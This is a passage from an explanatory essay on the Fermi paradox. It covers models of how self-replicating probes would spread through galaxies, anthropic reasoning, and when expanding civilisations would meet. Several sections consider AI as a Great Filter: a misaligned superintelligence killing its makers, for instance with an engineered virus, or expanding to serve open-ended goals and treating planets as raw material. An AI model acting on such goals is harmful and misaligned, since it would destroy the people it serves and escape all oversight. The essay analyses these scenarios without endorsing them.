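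The probes would need to last up to 770,000 years and steer towards stars that move hundreds of light-years in that time. The plan also requires a probe for every star. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) cites simulations by Rasmus Bjørk in which small fleets travelled between stars at a tenth of light speed without copying themselves. Eight probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the galaxy.

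### Colonies that stop expanding

In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis suggested that an expansion could stall because some colonies lose interest. In his model, as Wiley describes it, each star has about five neighbours within range, and each new colony has a one in three chance of being the kind that sends out ships. The others never do. If the chance is below a critical value, the expansion always ends with the active colonies trapped inside a shell of inactive ones. Above that value, it can continue indefinitely but leaves pockets of unvisited stars.

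The number of neighbours matters as much as the colonists' attitudes. A colony with five neighbours, one of which is its parent, can settle at most four new stars. On average, about 1.3 of those four will send out ships of their own, barely more than the one needed for expansion to continue, and competition between colonies for the same stars lowers that average further. With 17 neighbours in range, the average could be as high as 5.3, and expansion would be much less likely to stall.

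Wiley objected that the shell holds only if its colonies never change. He ran one version of the simulation in which colonies eventually died, leaving gaps for others to pass through, and another in which they had a small chance of changing their minds. Both versions filled the space, even at the same one-in-three chance that had trapped the original expansion. Colony death can also end an expansion if colonies die before sending out enough ships.

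Probes that share one goal would not split into some that keep expanding and others that stop. For them, the one in three chance in Landis's model would instead represent the chance that a probe arrives and works, and a broken probe would not stop the next one from trying the same star. Landis's limit on expansion would apply again if some probes' goals changed so that they stopped expanding but kept other probes out.

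Population growth could also make colonisation fail. Colin McInnes calculated in 2002 that if a population grows by 1 per cent a year and spreads out to keep its density constant, its frontier would have to move faster than light once it is 300 light-years from home, after about 8,000 years. The population then becomes crowded and collapses. At Wiley's front speed of 5 per cent of light speed, it reaches this limit only 15 light-years from home. But the limit applies only to a population that cannot stop growing. An AI could stop the copying in each system once it had enough machines there, while the frontier kept moving.

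### Slingshots around stars

Nicholson and Forgan simulated single and self-replicating probes exploring boxes of up to 200,000 stars. The probes had a top speed under power of about nine kilometres a second, but some could gain speed through slingshots, swinging past moving stars as spacecraft do with planets. Without slingshots, a single probe took about 10 billion years to visit every star in the largest box, and self-replicating probes took 5 to 10 million years. Slingshots cut the single probe's time to 100 million years and the self-replicating probes' time to one million.

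The last 1 per cent of stars took a disproportionate share of the time, nearly two-thirds when the probes used slingshots. Each probe claimed its next star as soon as it was free, so a distant probe could claim a star that a closer one would have reached sooner. Better coordination would fix this, though the simulated probes already received instant updates on what all the others were doing, which is unrealistic.

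Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated to the whole galaxy and got roughly 100 million years without slingshots and 10 million with them. The longer estimate cannot be right, because a probe flying at nine kilometres a second would take 3.3 billion years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years. The shorter estimate is consistent with the speed of their slingshot probes, which reached about 1 per cent of light speed.

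But those probes never stop. They build their copies in flight from interstellar gas, and the copying takes no extra time. At a density of one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a one-square-metre scoop would collect about a twentieth of a gram per parsec, almost none of it metal. A probe that needs rock has to brake, and then it loses the speed it gained from slingshots. Slingshots would also do little for faster probes. By Nicholson and Forgan's formula, swinging past a star like the Sun changes the velocity of a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed by at most 13 kilometres a second, or 0.04 per cent.

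### Moving stars and habitable worlds

Stars also carry their colonies around the galaxy. According to Kipping, a 2019 model by Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included both the random motions of stars and the shear of the galaxy's disc. A colony with no suitable star in range can wait for one to drift closer. A star moving at 30 kilometres a second relative to its neighbours travels ten light-years in 100,000 years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that even slow ships could fill the galaxy in much less time than it has existed, though parts could remain empty if colonies died out.

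The motion of the stars would greatly help probes as slow as Tipler's, which travel no faster than many stars drift. It would make little difference to probes that cross the galaxy in six million years, since a star drifting at 30 kilometres a second moves only 600 light-years in that time.

Some regions also stay empty in the 2019 model because some worlds are more habitable than others and settlers pass many of them by, which is called the Aurora effect. If only one star in a thousand had a suitable world, a colony whose ships could travel ten light-years would usually have none within reach. Kipping thinks this limit would be much weaker for machines. They do not need air, oceans or a mild climate, and Tipler expected almost every star system to have asteroids they could use. Dim stars could also power them. Proxima Centauri gives off less than 0.2 per cent as much light as the Sun, but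 that is still about 30 billion times the power humanity used in 2019.

Machines need elements heavier than helium, and Ellery expects probes to favour stars rich in them. But a system with a thousandth as much rock as ours would still contain far more than one probe needs to copy itself. A shortage of rock would therefore hardly delay the next launch, though it would limit what an AI could build there in the long run.

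## What the empty sky says about probes launched elsewhere

If probes can fill the Milky Way within a billion years or two, even at Tipler's modest speeds, one launch long ago should have left some of them here. Hart's argument, with Tipler's self-replicating probes added, goes like this:

1. The galaxy is far older than the Earth, so if technological civilisations were common, many would have arisen long before ours.
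2. At least one of them would have launched self-replicating probes.
3. Those probes would have reached the Solar System by now.
4. There are no probes here, so there were no such civilisations.

The absence of probes here directly shows only that nobody launched any that reached us. Inferring that there are no aliens either requires step 2, and most critics attack that step or the next one. Kipping recounts that Sagan and Newman suggested probes might have deliberately passed us by because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilisations might have built machines to hunt other people's probes. Duncan Forgan later found that hunters would not reduce the number of probes by much. He also doubted that a whole galaxy could keep to one policy of leaving us alone, because it is so large and messages can't travel faster than light. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*,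 questions whether a civilisation that starts expanding would continue forever. If expanders eventually lose interest, the galaxy could contain a steady population of them without ever filling up.

Many of these objections are weaker if the launcher is a misaligned superintelligence with an open-ended goal. It would have little reason to spare us out of courtesy, and it would try hard not to lose interest.

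### From one galaxy to the whole universe

Tipler also thought that probes from other galaxies should have filled most of the universe by now, but he never worked out how much the expansion of space would limit their spread. Kipping calculates this with a deliberately simple infection model, in which an infected galaxy stays infected and produces no new observers. The model's three inputs are the spawn rate λ, or how often an untouched galaxy starts an expansion; the speed u at which each expansion spreads; and the earliest possible launch date t₀.

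The calculation counts the expansions that could have reached a given galaxy by time t. As before, a is the factor by which space has stretched relative to today, and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume.

1. An expansion that starts at time t′ has by time t covered a distance χ, measured on today's map of the galaxies, equal to the integral of u/a from t′ to t.
2. Our galaxy is within reach of any launch at time t′ that happened inside a sphere of radius χ around it. Launches inside that sphere happen at a rate of nλ × (4/3)πχ³.
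3. Adding these up over all launch dates, and including any launch from the galaxy itself, gives the average number of expansions that would have reached it: X = λ(t − t₀) + (4π/3)nλ∫χ³dt′.
4. If launches are independent of one another, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−X). The infected fraction of all galaxies is therefore f = 1 − e^(−X).

Half the universe is infected when X reaches about 0.69.

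The first of Kipping's two starting dates is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old, has five planets smaller than the Earth, so small planets, probably rocky ones, existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. To this he adds the 4.5 billion years that the Earth took to produce us. He thinks this date is too cautious, since Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the oldest rocky planets and we are unlikely to be the fastest case of evolution. His second date is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. The table gives the results, with the last column and the third row calculated from his formula.

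| Speed | Earliest launch, after the Big Bang | Half the universe infected today | 99.9% infected today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 launch per 240,000 galaxies | 1 per 24,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million | 1 per 100,000 |
| Close to light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240 million | 1 per 24 million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion | 1 per 100 million |

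Kipping assumes about 100 billion stars per galaxy, so one launch per million galaxies is one per 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) stars. So few launches are enough because each expansion reaches so many galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, an expansion that started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would by now have spread 1.4 billion light-years in every direction and reached over three million galaxies. Later expansions would have reached fewer, and the average over all starting dates is nearly 700,000.

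We may simply live in the untouched half of a half-infected universe, which would have plenty of room for latecomers like us. Kipping replies that half-full is a tipping point, and that a small change in the inputs fills the rest. This is true of the speed, which is cubed in the formula, so doubling it from a tenth to a fifth of light speed would raise the infected share from 50 to 99.6 per cent. But the infected share changes slowly over time. With the earlier starting date, a universe that is half infected today was about 9 per cent infected when the Earth formed, and will be about 98 per cent infected ten billion years from now.

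The model also leaves out things that would slow an expansion. Its waves never lose speed, which would require probes to refuel on the way, and it treats a whole galaxy as infected the moment a wave arrives. Treating infection as instant hardly matters over billions of years. The constant spawn rate matters more, because it doesn't account for when stars and planets formed.

Kipping says the spawn rate has to be around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to fit our existence. He compares this to the fine-tuning of physical constants, though he says the spawn rate is not a fundamental constant. The comparison makes the number seem stranger than it is. A launch requires a suitable planet, the origin of life, complex life, intelligence, and then machines that can launch probes and have a reason to. Five independent steps with a chance of one in ten thousand each would give 10⁻²⁰.

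### What our own existence shows

Nobody would be alive in an infected galaxy to observe the sky, so every young civilisation finds itself in an untouched one, whether 1 per cent of the universe is infected or 99.9 per cent. How much we can learn from being in an untouched galaxy depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Kipping works through two answers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has set out.

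Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist (or all those of some relevant kind). In Kipping's model, all observers live in untouched galaxies. As long as some observers exist, we are equally likely to find ourselves in an untouched galaxy whatever fraction of galaxies is infected, so finding ourselves in one is not evidence for any particular fraction.

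The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping supposes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the spawn rate, λ, since the conditions that produce one produce the other. The number of observers is then proportional to λ multiplied by the untouched share of the universe, or λe^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and the dates. This number peaks at kλ = 1, because lower spawn rates produce fewer civilisations and higher ones leave less of the universe for them to arise in. At the peak, about 63 per cent of the universe is infected.

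That figure depends heavily on assuming that a fixed share of civilisations launch something. If young civilisations arise at rate r and a share s of them start an expansion, the spawn rate is rs and the number of observers is proportional to r × e^(−krs). If s can vary too, the self-indication assumption favours a universe with a great many young civilisations, hardly any of which ever expand, instead of one that is two-thirds full.

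Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, drew a similar conclusion about the Great Filter. Suppose that in one universe one planet in a billion produces a civilisation like ours, and all of these civilisations fill their galaxies. In another, one planet in a thousand produces such a civilisation, but only one in a million of these gets any further. Both universes have the same number of expansions and equally empty skies. The second has a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so the self-indication assumption gives it a million times the weight. In that universe, most of the filter is still ahead of us. Grace later argued in a thesis, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, that the self-sampling assumption also implies that the future steps of the filter are larger than we would otherwise think.

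Kipping uses the same assumption to argue that infections occur. Without them, he argues, the assumption would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which we do not observe, so something must be suppressing observers. He grants that infections are only one candidate. A filter that stops civilisations soon after they reach our stage would also keep the sky quiet, but it would mean fewer probes rather than more.

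### Whether the silence is good news about our own AI

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the empty sky is a reason for calm. It reasons that unless we are unique, many others have reached our stage and something has limited their growth. The limit might be self-destruction, but it can't be machines that keep consuming resources without bound, because we would see them.

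The argument is valid if civilisations like ours are common, but the empty sky limits only the product of r and s. In Kipping's slow case with the earlier start, more than half the universe is infected if there has been more than about one launch per million galaxies. If every galaxy has produced one civilisation with advanced AI, then fewer than one in a million of those AIs can have started an expansion, and we might reasonably expect ours not to. If only one galaxy in ten million has produced such a civilisation, every one of their AIs could have started an expansion and most of the universe would still be empty, so the empty sky would be no evidence about what ours will do.

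We could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites a 2019 argument by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord that we know so little about the biological steps that an empty galaxy should not surprise us. Whether the silence is reassuring therefore depends partly on the anthropic question. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption has a strong reason to think that civilisations are common and expansions rare. If so, probes from Earth are less likely to colonise the galaxy, but we are also less likely to get much further than we have.

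### AI as the Great Filter

AI is an obvious candidate for a filter just ahead of us. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) argues that a civilisation on one planet is easy to destroy, and that AI advances much faster than the ability to settle other planets. War between groups armed with AI might destroy a civilisation before it had built a superintelligence. If it did build one, the superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett estimates that a technological civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years.

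He then checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that have suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the lifetime in years of a civilisation that uses radio. With optimistic values for the biological terms, the result is 0.01 × L. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy, so it is no surprise that radio searches have missed them.

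This explains the lack of radio signals but makes the lack of probes harder to explain. Grace, who expects a filter ahead of us, and others have pointed out that an AI which destroys its makers and then expands isn't a filter, because it replaces one expanding civilisation with another. We should be able to see it, or it should already have reached us. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same difficulty. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy.

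Garrett's factor of 0.01 means that a new civilisation arises in the Milky Way every hundred years, or 50 million over the past five billion years. Nearly all of them would have ended because of AI. If even one of those disasters had left behind a machine that expanded, the galaxy should be full by now. Across the universe, assuming Kipping's slower speed and earlier start, no more than about one in 90 trillion such disasters could have produced an expanding machine without its copies infecting over half of all galaxies. Garrett notes that many biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude lower than the optimistic ones. But with those values there would be few civilisations in the first place, and AI would hardly be needed to explain the empty sky.

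*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* accepts that deadly probes cannot explain the silence as an ordinary filter, since "if this is true we should be dead". It suggests instead that the first civilisation releases probes that prevent all the others, and so finds itself alone. The essay admits that this works fully only if the probes travel faster than light. Otherwise, other civilisations would arise in places the probes had not yet reached, and some would see the probes coming.

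Probes travelling just below light speed would follow closely behind the light from their launch. Ignoring the expansion of space, a front travelling at 99 per cent of light speed from a billion light-years away would arrive only ten million years after that light. At a tenth of light speed, the gap would be nine billion years. An empty sky is therefore much better evidence against slow expansions than against fast ones.

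### AIs that die with their makers

AI can explain the silence only if something stops the machines as well as their makers. According to *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, the AIs must either kill themselves after killing their makers or decide against expansion "every single time".

The early wars Garrett describes would meet the first condition, because an AI that still relied on people for power stations and chips would not outlast them. The more capable AI in his later scenario would survive without people, because he expects a superintelligence to need no support from its makers. The filter would therefore have to take effect before machines could run an industry by themselves, and if there were 50 million civilisations, it would have to do so in every one.

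Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects humanity and other intelligent species to die out gradually from low birth rates. He fits a curve to past birth rates and projects that women will eventually average 1.35 children each, well below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. The world's population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, then fall to 10 million around 2550 and 10,000 around 3000. Machines would take over more and more of the work, but as tools, and would stop when nobody was left to use them. He infers from the empty sky that machines never become conscious, "otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe".

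But a probe does not need to be conscious to copy itself. Freitas's design has thirteen kinds of robot and a long list of instructions, and none of it depends on whether the robots have experiences. Dougan's timetable also leaves at least five centuries in which people have highly capable machines and could ask them to launch a probe. And we would see no machines, conscious or not, if nobody had ever existed elsewhere to build them.

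### AIs that stay at home

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in May 2026 that AIs might be sensible enough not to expand. He argues that a civilisation hands more of its decisions to AI as it becomes too complicated for its members to manage. According to Universe Today, he thinks a truly rational AI would reject human motives for space travel such as romance. If the main reasons for filling a galaxy are motives like these and prestige, no one would fill it.

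The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that natural selection, which has favoured the fittest, won't govern the development of machines, which "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes this claim and disputes it.

A perfectly rational AI can still expand if its goal calls for more matter and energy. Popov's argument concerns AIs that inherit their makers' projects and then abandon them on reflection. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would expand to other stars to build more computers, not to gain prestige. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that one-way probes bring the sender no return on investment. That is true for a company with shareholders, but an AI whose goal counts results anywhere would count a theorem proved a thousand light-years away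 as a return.

AIs might also prefer to concentrate on a small region. John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. Another proposal is that they are waiting for the universe to cool, when the same energy will allow more computation, though critics have objected to the proposal's thermodynamics. In either case, an AI might still send probes to secure distant matter, as a reserve or to keep it from rivals, while doing its computing at home.

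The main difficulty is that restraint has to be nearly universal. Kipping reports that Jason Wright and colleagues call such explanations the "monocultural fallacy" because they require every civilisation to make the same choice. If each galaxy had produced one AI able to expand, a million AIs would have to stay at home for every one that left at a tenth of light speed, or a billion for every one that left close to light speed. A shared obstacle could stop that many, but a shared preference for staying at home is less plausible unless something about building a superintelligence pushes all of them towards the same goals.

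### AIs that expand quietly

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts that AI might reject galactic empires but thinks it would still want backups. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* he argues that it would send some if pV > c, where p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on survival, and c is the cost of the probes. He imagines ten-kilogram probes, each needing about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to reach 1 per cent of light speed. That is about nine hours of the sunlight falling on a square kilometre near the Earth. He estimates that one launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star system within 100 light-years. If each probe then produced two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

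With c so small, almost any value of p is large enough. But the inequality leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. If q is the chance that they change and come back to destroy their makers, the condition is closer to (p − q)V > c, and when q exceeds p, launching is not worthwhile however small c is. Ivliev expects AIs to deal with this by inspecting the probes and limiting how often they copy themselves, rather than by launching none.

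These probes would be hard to detect even if they weren't trying to hide. If a billion of them each used a megawatt, together they would use one part in 400 billion of the Sun's output. They would also have reasons to keep out of the way, such as to avoid interfering with living planets.

Ivliev also argues that if any old civilisation in our part of the galaxy had reached the stage where machines can run an industry in space, even its quiet probes would probably have left something here. He thinks the simplest explanation for their absence is that no such civilisation reached it. He therefore places the filter before that stage, which he guesses we are 50 to 200 years from reaching. Garrett's disasters could be that filter if they happened early enough to destroy the machines as well.

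*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) takes the opposite view, that the machines are almost everywhere and ignore us. For the paper, Alex De Visscher ran the Drake equation many times with random inputs and added AI as a possible successor to each civilisation. AI dominated the Milky Way in most runs, and the universe in virtually all of them. De Visscher assumes that each AI works to keep its makers' species alive, and that it would see other living things as neither a threat nor a resource. The explanation depends on the second assumption, because an AI like Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats a planet as raw material, and a single AI of that kind would be enough to stop the sky from looking empty.

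### What astronomers have looked for

The explanations lead to different expectations about what a thorough search would find.

| If the sky is quiet because… | In the Solar System | Around other stars and in other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| nobody else has got this far | nothing | nothing artificial, though perhaps simple life |
| AIs die with their makers | nothing | short-lived radio signals, ruins |
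| AIs stay at home | nothing | now and then a single star with heavy engineering around it |
| AIs expand quietly | small, old and probably inactive probes | faint local oddities |
| AIs expand near light speed and have not arrived | nothing | almost nothing until shortly before they arrive |

Large-scale engineering should be the easiest to detect. A Dyson swarm would have to radiate away the energy it collects, so it would glow in the infrared, most brightly at wavelengths of 10 to 20 micrometres. Ellery reports that searches with the infrared space telescopes IRAS and ISO found no such swarms. Dust around young stars and red giants gives off a similar glow, which makes a faint or partial swarm easy to miss. An unfinished swarm might also block some of its star's light. Tabby's star has dimmed erratically by as much as 20 per cent, and Ellery says that nobody has established the cause.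 Irregular dimming alone is weak evidence of engineering, and he recommends looking for stars that show both irregular dimming and excess heat.

If swarms surrounded most of a galaxy's stars, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. A survey called G-HAT searched data from NASA's WISE telescope for galaxies like this and found no obvious cases, according to Ivliev.

That result counts heavily against many slow expansions in which an AI uses all the energy it can get. In Kipping's model, if machines fill half the universe, spread at a tenth of light speed and started at the earlier date, more than a quarter of the galaxies a billion light-years away should look infected to us, even allowing for the fact that ours is not. If infection meant swarms around most stars, surveys would have found many such galaxies. Kipping's model doesn't require infected galaxies to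 look any different, so the survey leaves room for quiet machines. It also leaves room for fast ones whose light has barely reached us.

Searches closer to home have covered much less. The planets, the Moon and the asteroid belt are still here, which rules out any earlier visit by machines that consume whole planetary systems. Something the size of Freitas's 346,000-tonne factory would probably be visible on the Moon if it stood in the open, but a ten-kilogram probe might not be. The sharpest pictures from lunar orbit have pixels about half a metre across, so such a probe could fit inside one pixel, and a complete map of the Moon at that resolution would have about 150 trillion pixels. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested searching those pictures for alien artefacts.

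Ellery suggests looking for chemical traces instead. If a probe had set up a factory on the Moon, the factory's nuclear reactor could have left unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium in the soil, which would remain long after the machinery had gone. Traces of mining on asteroids would be much harder to tell from natural damage. He also proposes that a visiting probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in return for the resources it took, perhaps a machine that could build anything, for us to find once we were advanced enough to dig it up.

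Nobody has found any of these things, but few people have looked. Ivliev would give most weight to careful searches of places where a small object could last for billions of years, such as the lunar surface and the Trojan asteroids, which share a planet's orbit. If those searches also found nothing, quiet expansion would be harder to believe, and it would be more likely that no one in our part of the galaxy has ever launched such probes.

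## When probes from Earth would meet other expanding civilisations

Telescopes show distant galaxies as they were long ago, so galaxies that look empty from Earth may since have been occupied. If an AI launched probes today, other expanding civilisations may already hold many of the galaxies it was targeting. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated how common such civilisations are and how soon two of them would meet. Their estimate starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

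### Why humans seem to have arrived early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old. Roughly 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest can shine for about 20 trillion years. If planets around small stars can support life, nearly all the time in which civilisations could evolve is still to come.

Our date looks stranger still if evolution had to get through several "hard steps". The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that a species like ours depends on one or more changes so unlikely that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are n such steps, which have to happen in order, and that step i takes aᵢ years on average. The chance that they all happen within a much shorter time T is approximately

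Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the far future. Hanson and colleagues combined this relationship with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. They found that over 99 per cent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years. With six steps, we would be in roughly the first tenth of advanced life to appear, even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years.

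Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and hardly any cell gets them all. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and around 40 per cent of people develop cancer. Similarly, the universe could contain some civilisations even if almost every planet fails to produce one.

Hanson and colleagues offer an explanation for why humanity appeared so early, when long-lived planets could remain habitable for trillions of years. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in the space they hold, every young civilisation has to appear before the empty space runs out. Compared with the others that appear before then, ours is not especially early.

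### Three numbers and where they come from

In the model, an expanding civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed s, visibly changes the space it occupies, and gives up territory only to another expanding civilisation. The chance that one has arisen in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, provided no other has already taken the region. The timescale k sets how common these civilisations are, and the power n comes from the number of hard steps.

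Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from the Earth's history. If all n steps occur within a limited time, they divide it into n + 1 intervals of equal average length, however difficult each step was, just as n random points would divide a line. The last interval is the time left after the final step. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain for complex life, which implies about 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9 steps. The first interval is the time life took to appear, roughly 0.4 billion years, which implies 12.5 steps. These estimates differ so much that the Earth's history only weakly supports any particular number. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

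To find k, they treat our date as a random draw from all the dates on which expanding civilisations begin. This works even if no civilisation from Earth ever expands. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you could jump there, whether or not you do.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. In their model, when a typical expanding civilisation begins, others already hold between a third and a half of space. If they spread slowly, we should see their territories as patches much larger than the full Moon. We should see hardly any if they spread at close to light speed, because their probes would arrive soon after their light.

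Kipping objects that no experiment could refute this claim about speed. Hanson replies in a blog post, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, that long before we meet any such machines, we will learn from engineering how fast they can travel. That would test whether the speed is possible, but not whether expanding civilisations exist, since we would also see an empty sky if there were none.

### Running the model

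The simulation works like this:

1. The program scatters 100 million possible starting points at random through a block of space and gives them dates that follow the power law.
2. Beginning with the earliest, it deletes every starting point that lies in territory an earlier civilisation has already reached.
3. The remaining civilisations spread until they touch.
4. To convert the model's time into years, the program places our own date at a random rank among the remaining starting dates.

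Distances are measured on today's map of the galaxies, and the civilisations maintain their speed by stopping for fuel and materials on the way.

On these assumptions, expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If they stop where they meet, each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A civilisation expanding from Earth would meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives two of the scenarios in more detail. Its ranges cover the middle half of the outcomes. The last row is speed multiplied by time, ignoring the expansion of space.

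| | Half of light speed, n = 6 | Three-quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dates, after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time from start to first meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Time within which 1 per cent have a first meeting | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| Distance travelled before the first meeting | 240 million to 1.1 billion light-years | 140 to 660 million light-years |

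The speed of expansion does not affect the time before a first meeting. Slower civilisations start closer together in space because each one prevents fewer others from arising, and this offsets their lower speed. Meetings come sooner in the second scenario because a higher n makes the starting dates closer together.

These figures include civilisations that can already see others when they begin. In the first scenario, more than three-quarters of them can, so a sky as empty as ours would be unusual. A civilisation with an empty sky would tend to wait longer than the times in the table.

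Neighbouring civilisations would greatly reduce the territory an AI from Earth could take. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a territory of 30 million galaxies would fill a sphere about 1.5 billion light-years in radius, and one of 100,000 would fill a sphere of about 230 million. Without neighbours, probes that kept refuelling and travelled at half the speed of light could reach galaxies up to 8.25 billion light-years away. Even the larger territory is less than 1 per cent of the volume within that distance.

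Neighbouring civilisations also increase the territory an AI loses by delaying. If it sets out a year late, each border is closer to home by the distance its probes cover in half a year. With first meetings between 490 million and 2.2 billion years away in every direction, it would lose between 0.7 and 3 billionths of its territory for each year of delay. That is roughly four to seventeen times the loss from the expansion of space alone, but still small enough for a cautious AI to wait.

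### Fifty million light-years or several hundred million

Probes travelling at half the speed of light would take 100 million years to cover the fifty million alien-free light-years at the end of *AI 2027*. In both scenarios in the table, the chance of a meeting that soon is less than one in four. A sphere of that radius would contain only about 1,000 galaxies, a hundredth of the smallest territory that Hanson and colleagues expect. The story's figure is therefore reasonable as a cautious minimum, and the typical distance would be several times greater.

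In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect probes from Earth to meet other expanding civilisations after hundreds of millions of years. This is towards the early end of the model's range.

Both estimates would need changing if expanding civilisations were hard to see. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that these civilisations' territories look only slightly different from untouched space. In that case, we could not infer their speed of expansion from an empty-looking sky, and astronomers might find long circular arcs where the territories end. If every civilisation expanded at a tenth of light speed, the times in the table would stay the same but the distances would shrink. With n = 6, there would be a one in four chance of a first meeting within about fifty million light-years, the same distance as in *AI 2027*.

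### What happens without the hard steps

The puzzle of why we appeared so early depends heavily on hard steps, which may never have existed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was unlikely.

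Mills and colleagues give other possible reasons. The first organisms to make a change may have taken all the available space and resources, which kept others from making the same change later. They may also have destroyed the conditions that made the change possible. For example, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and later added oxygen to it.

Evidence of other attempts may also have disappeared. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell that was an ancestor of plants and algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a permanent part of itself. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing between 90 and 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion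 years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

On this view, each change became likely once the Earth's surface was ready for it, and humans took billions of years to appear because the planet changed slowly. Mills and colleagues present this account as an alternative for others to test, not as a disproof of the hard steps. They acknowledge that the five candidates are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts.

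Hanson's model can include some delays of this kind, which leave less time for hard steps and so reduce n. If waiting for the right environment accounts for all the time evolution took, n falls to zero. Longer-lived planets then gain no advantage from their extra time, and a deadline is much less necessary to explain when we appeared.

Without hard steps, however, it is harder to explain why nobody has reached us. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, calculated that an expanding civilisation could have reached us by now from any of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets. If most of those planets produced a civilisation like ours, no more than about one in 10¹⁶ of those civilisations can have expanded. An AI from Earth would then also be extremely unlikely to expand.

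Hanson finds such a low chance hard to believe, since interstellar travel looks feasible. He finds it easier to believe that planets like the Earth are very rare, or that life usually gets permanently stuck in an early form. If a planet had only one chance at some crucial change, that would make civilisations rare without making them late, because a planet that failed would gain nothing from extra time.

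Calculating how expansions fill space does not require hard steps. S. Jay Olson had already developed such a calculation in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), and Kipping describes the infection model as a simplified version of it. In Olson's model, the rate at which expansions start can change over time.

Olson estimated the speed and overall rate much as Hanson and colleagues later did, but used a more complicated history of starting dates than their power law. The conclusions of Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) held up fairly well under substantial changes to that history. Olson also notes that the model is compatible with a universe with no expanding civilisations. Without the hard steps, we can therefore still calculate when expanding civilisations would meet, but we have one less reason to think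 they exist.

### How much our own existence tells us

The two anthropic assumptions from the discussion of the empty sky give very different estimates of how many neighbouring civilisations to expect. Finnveden calculated the implications of the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist.

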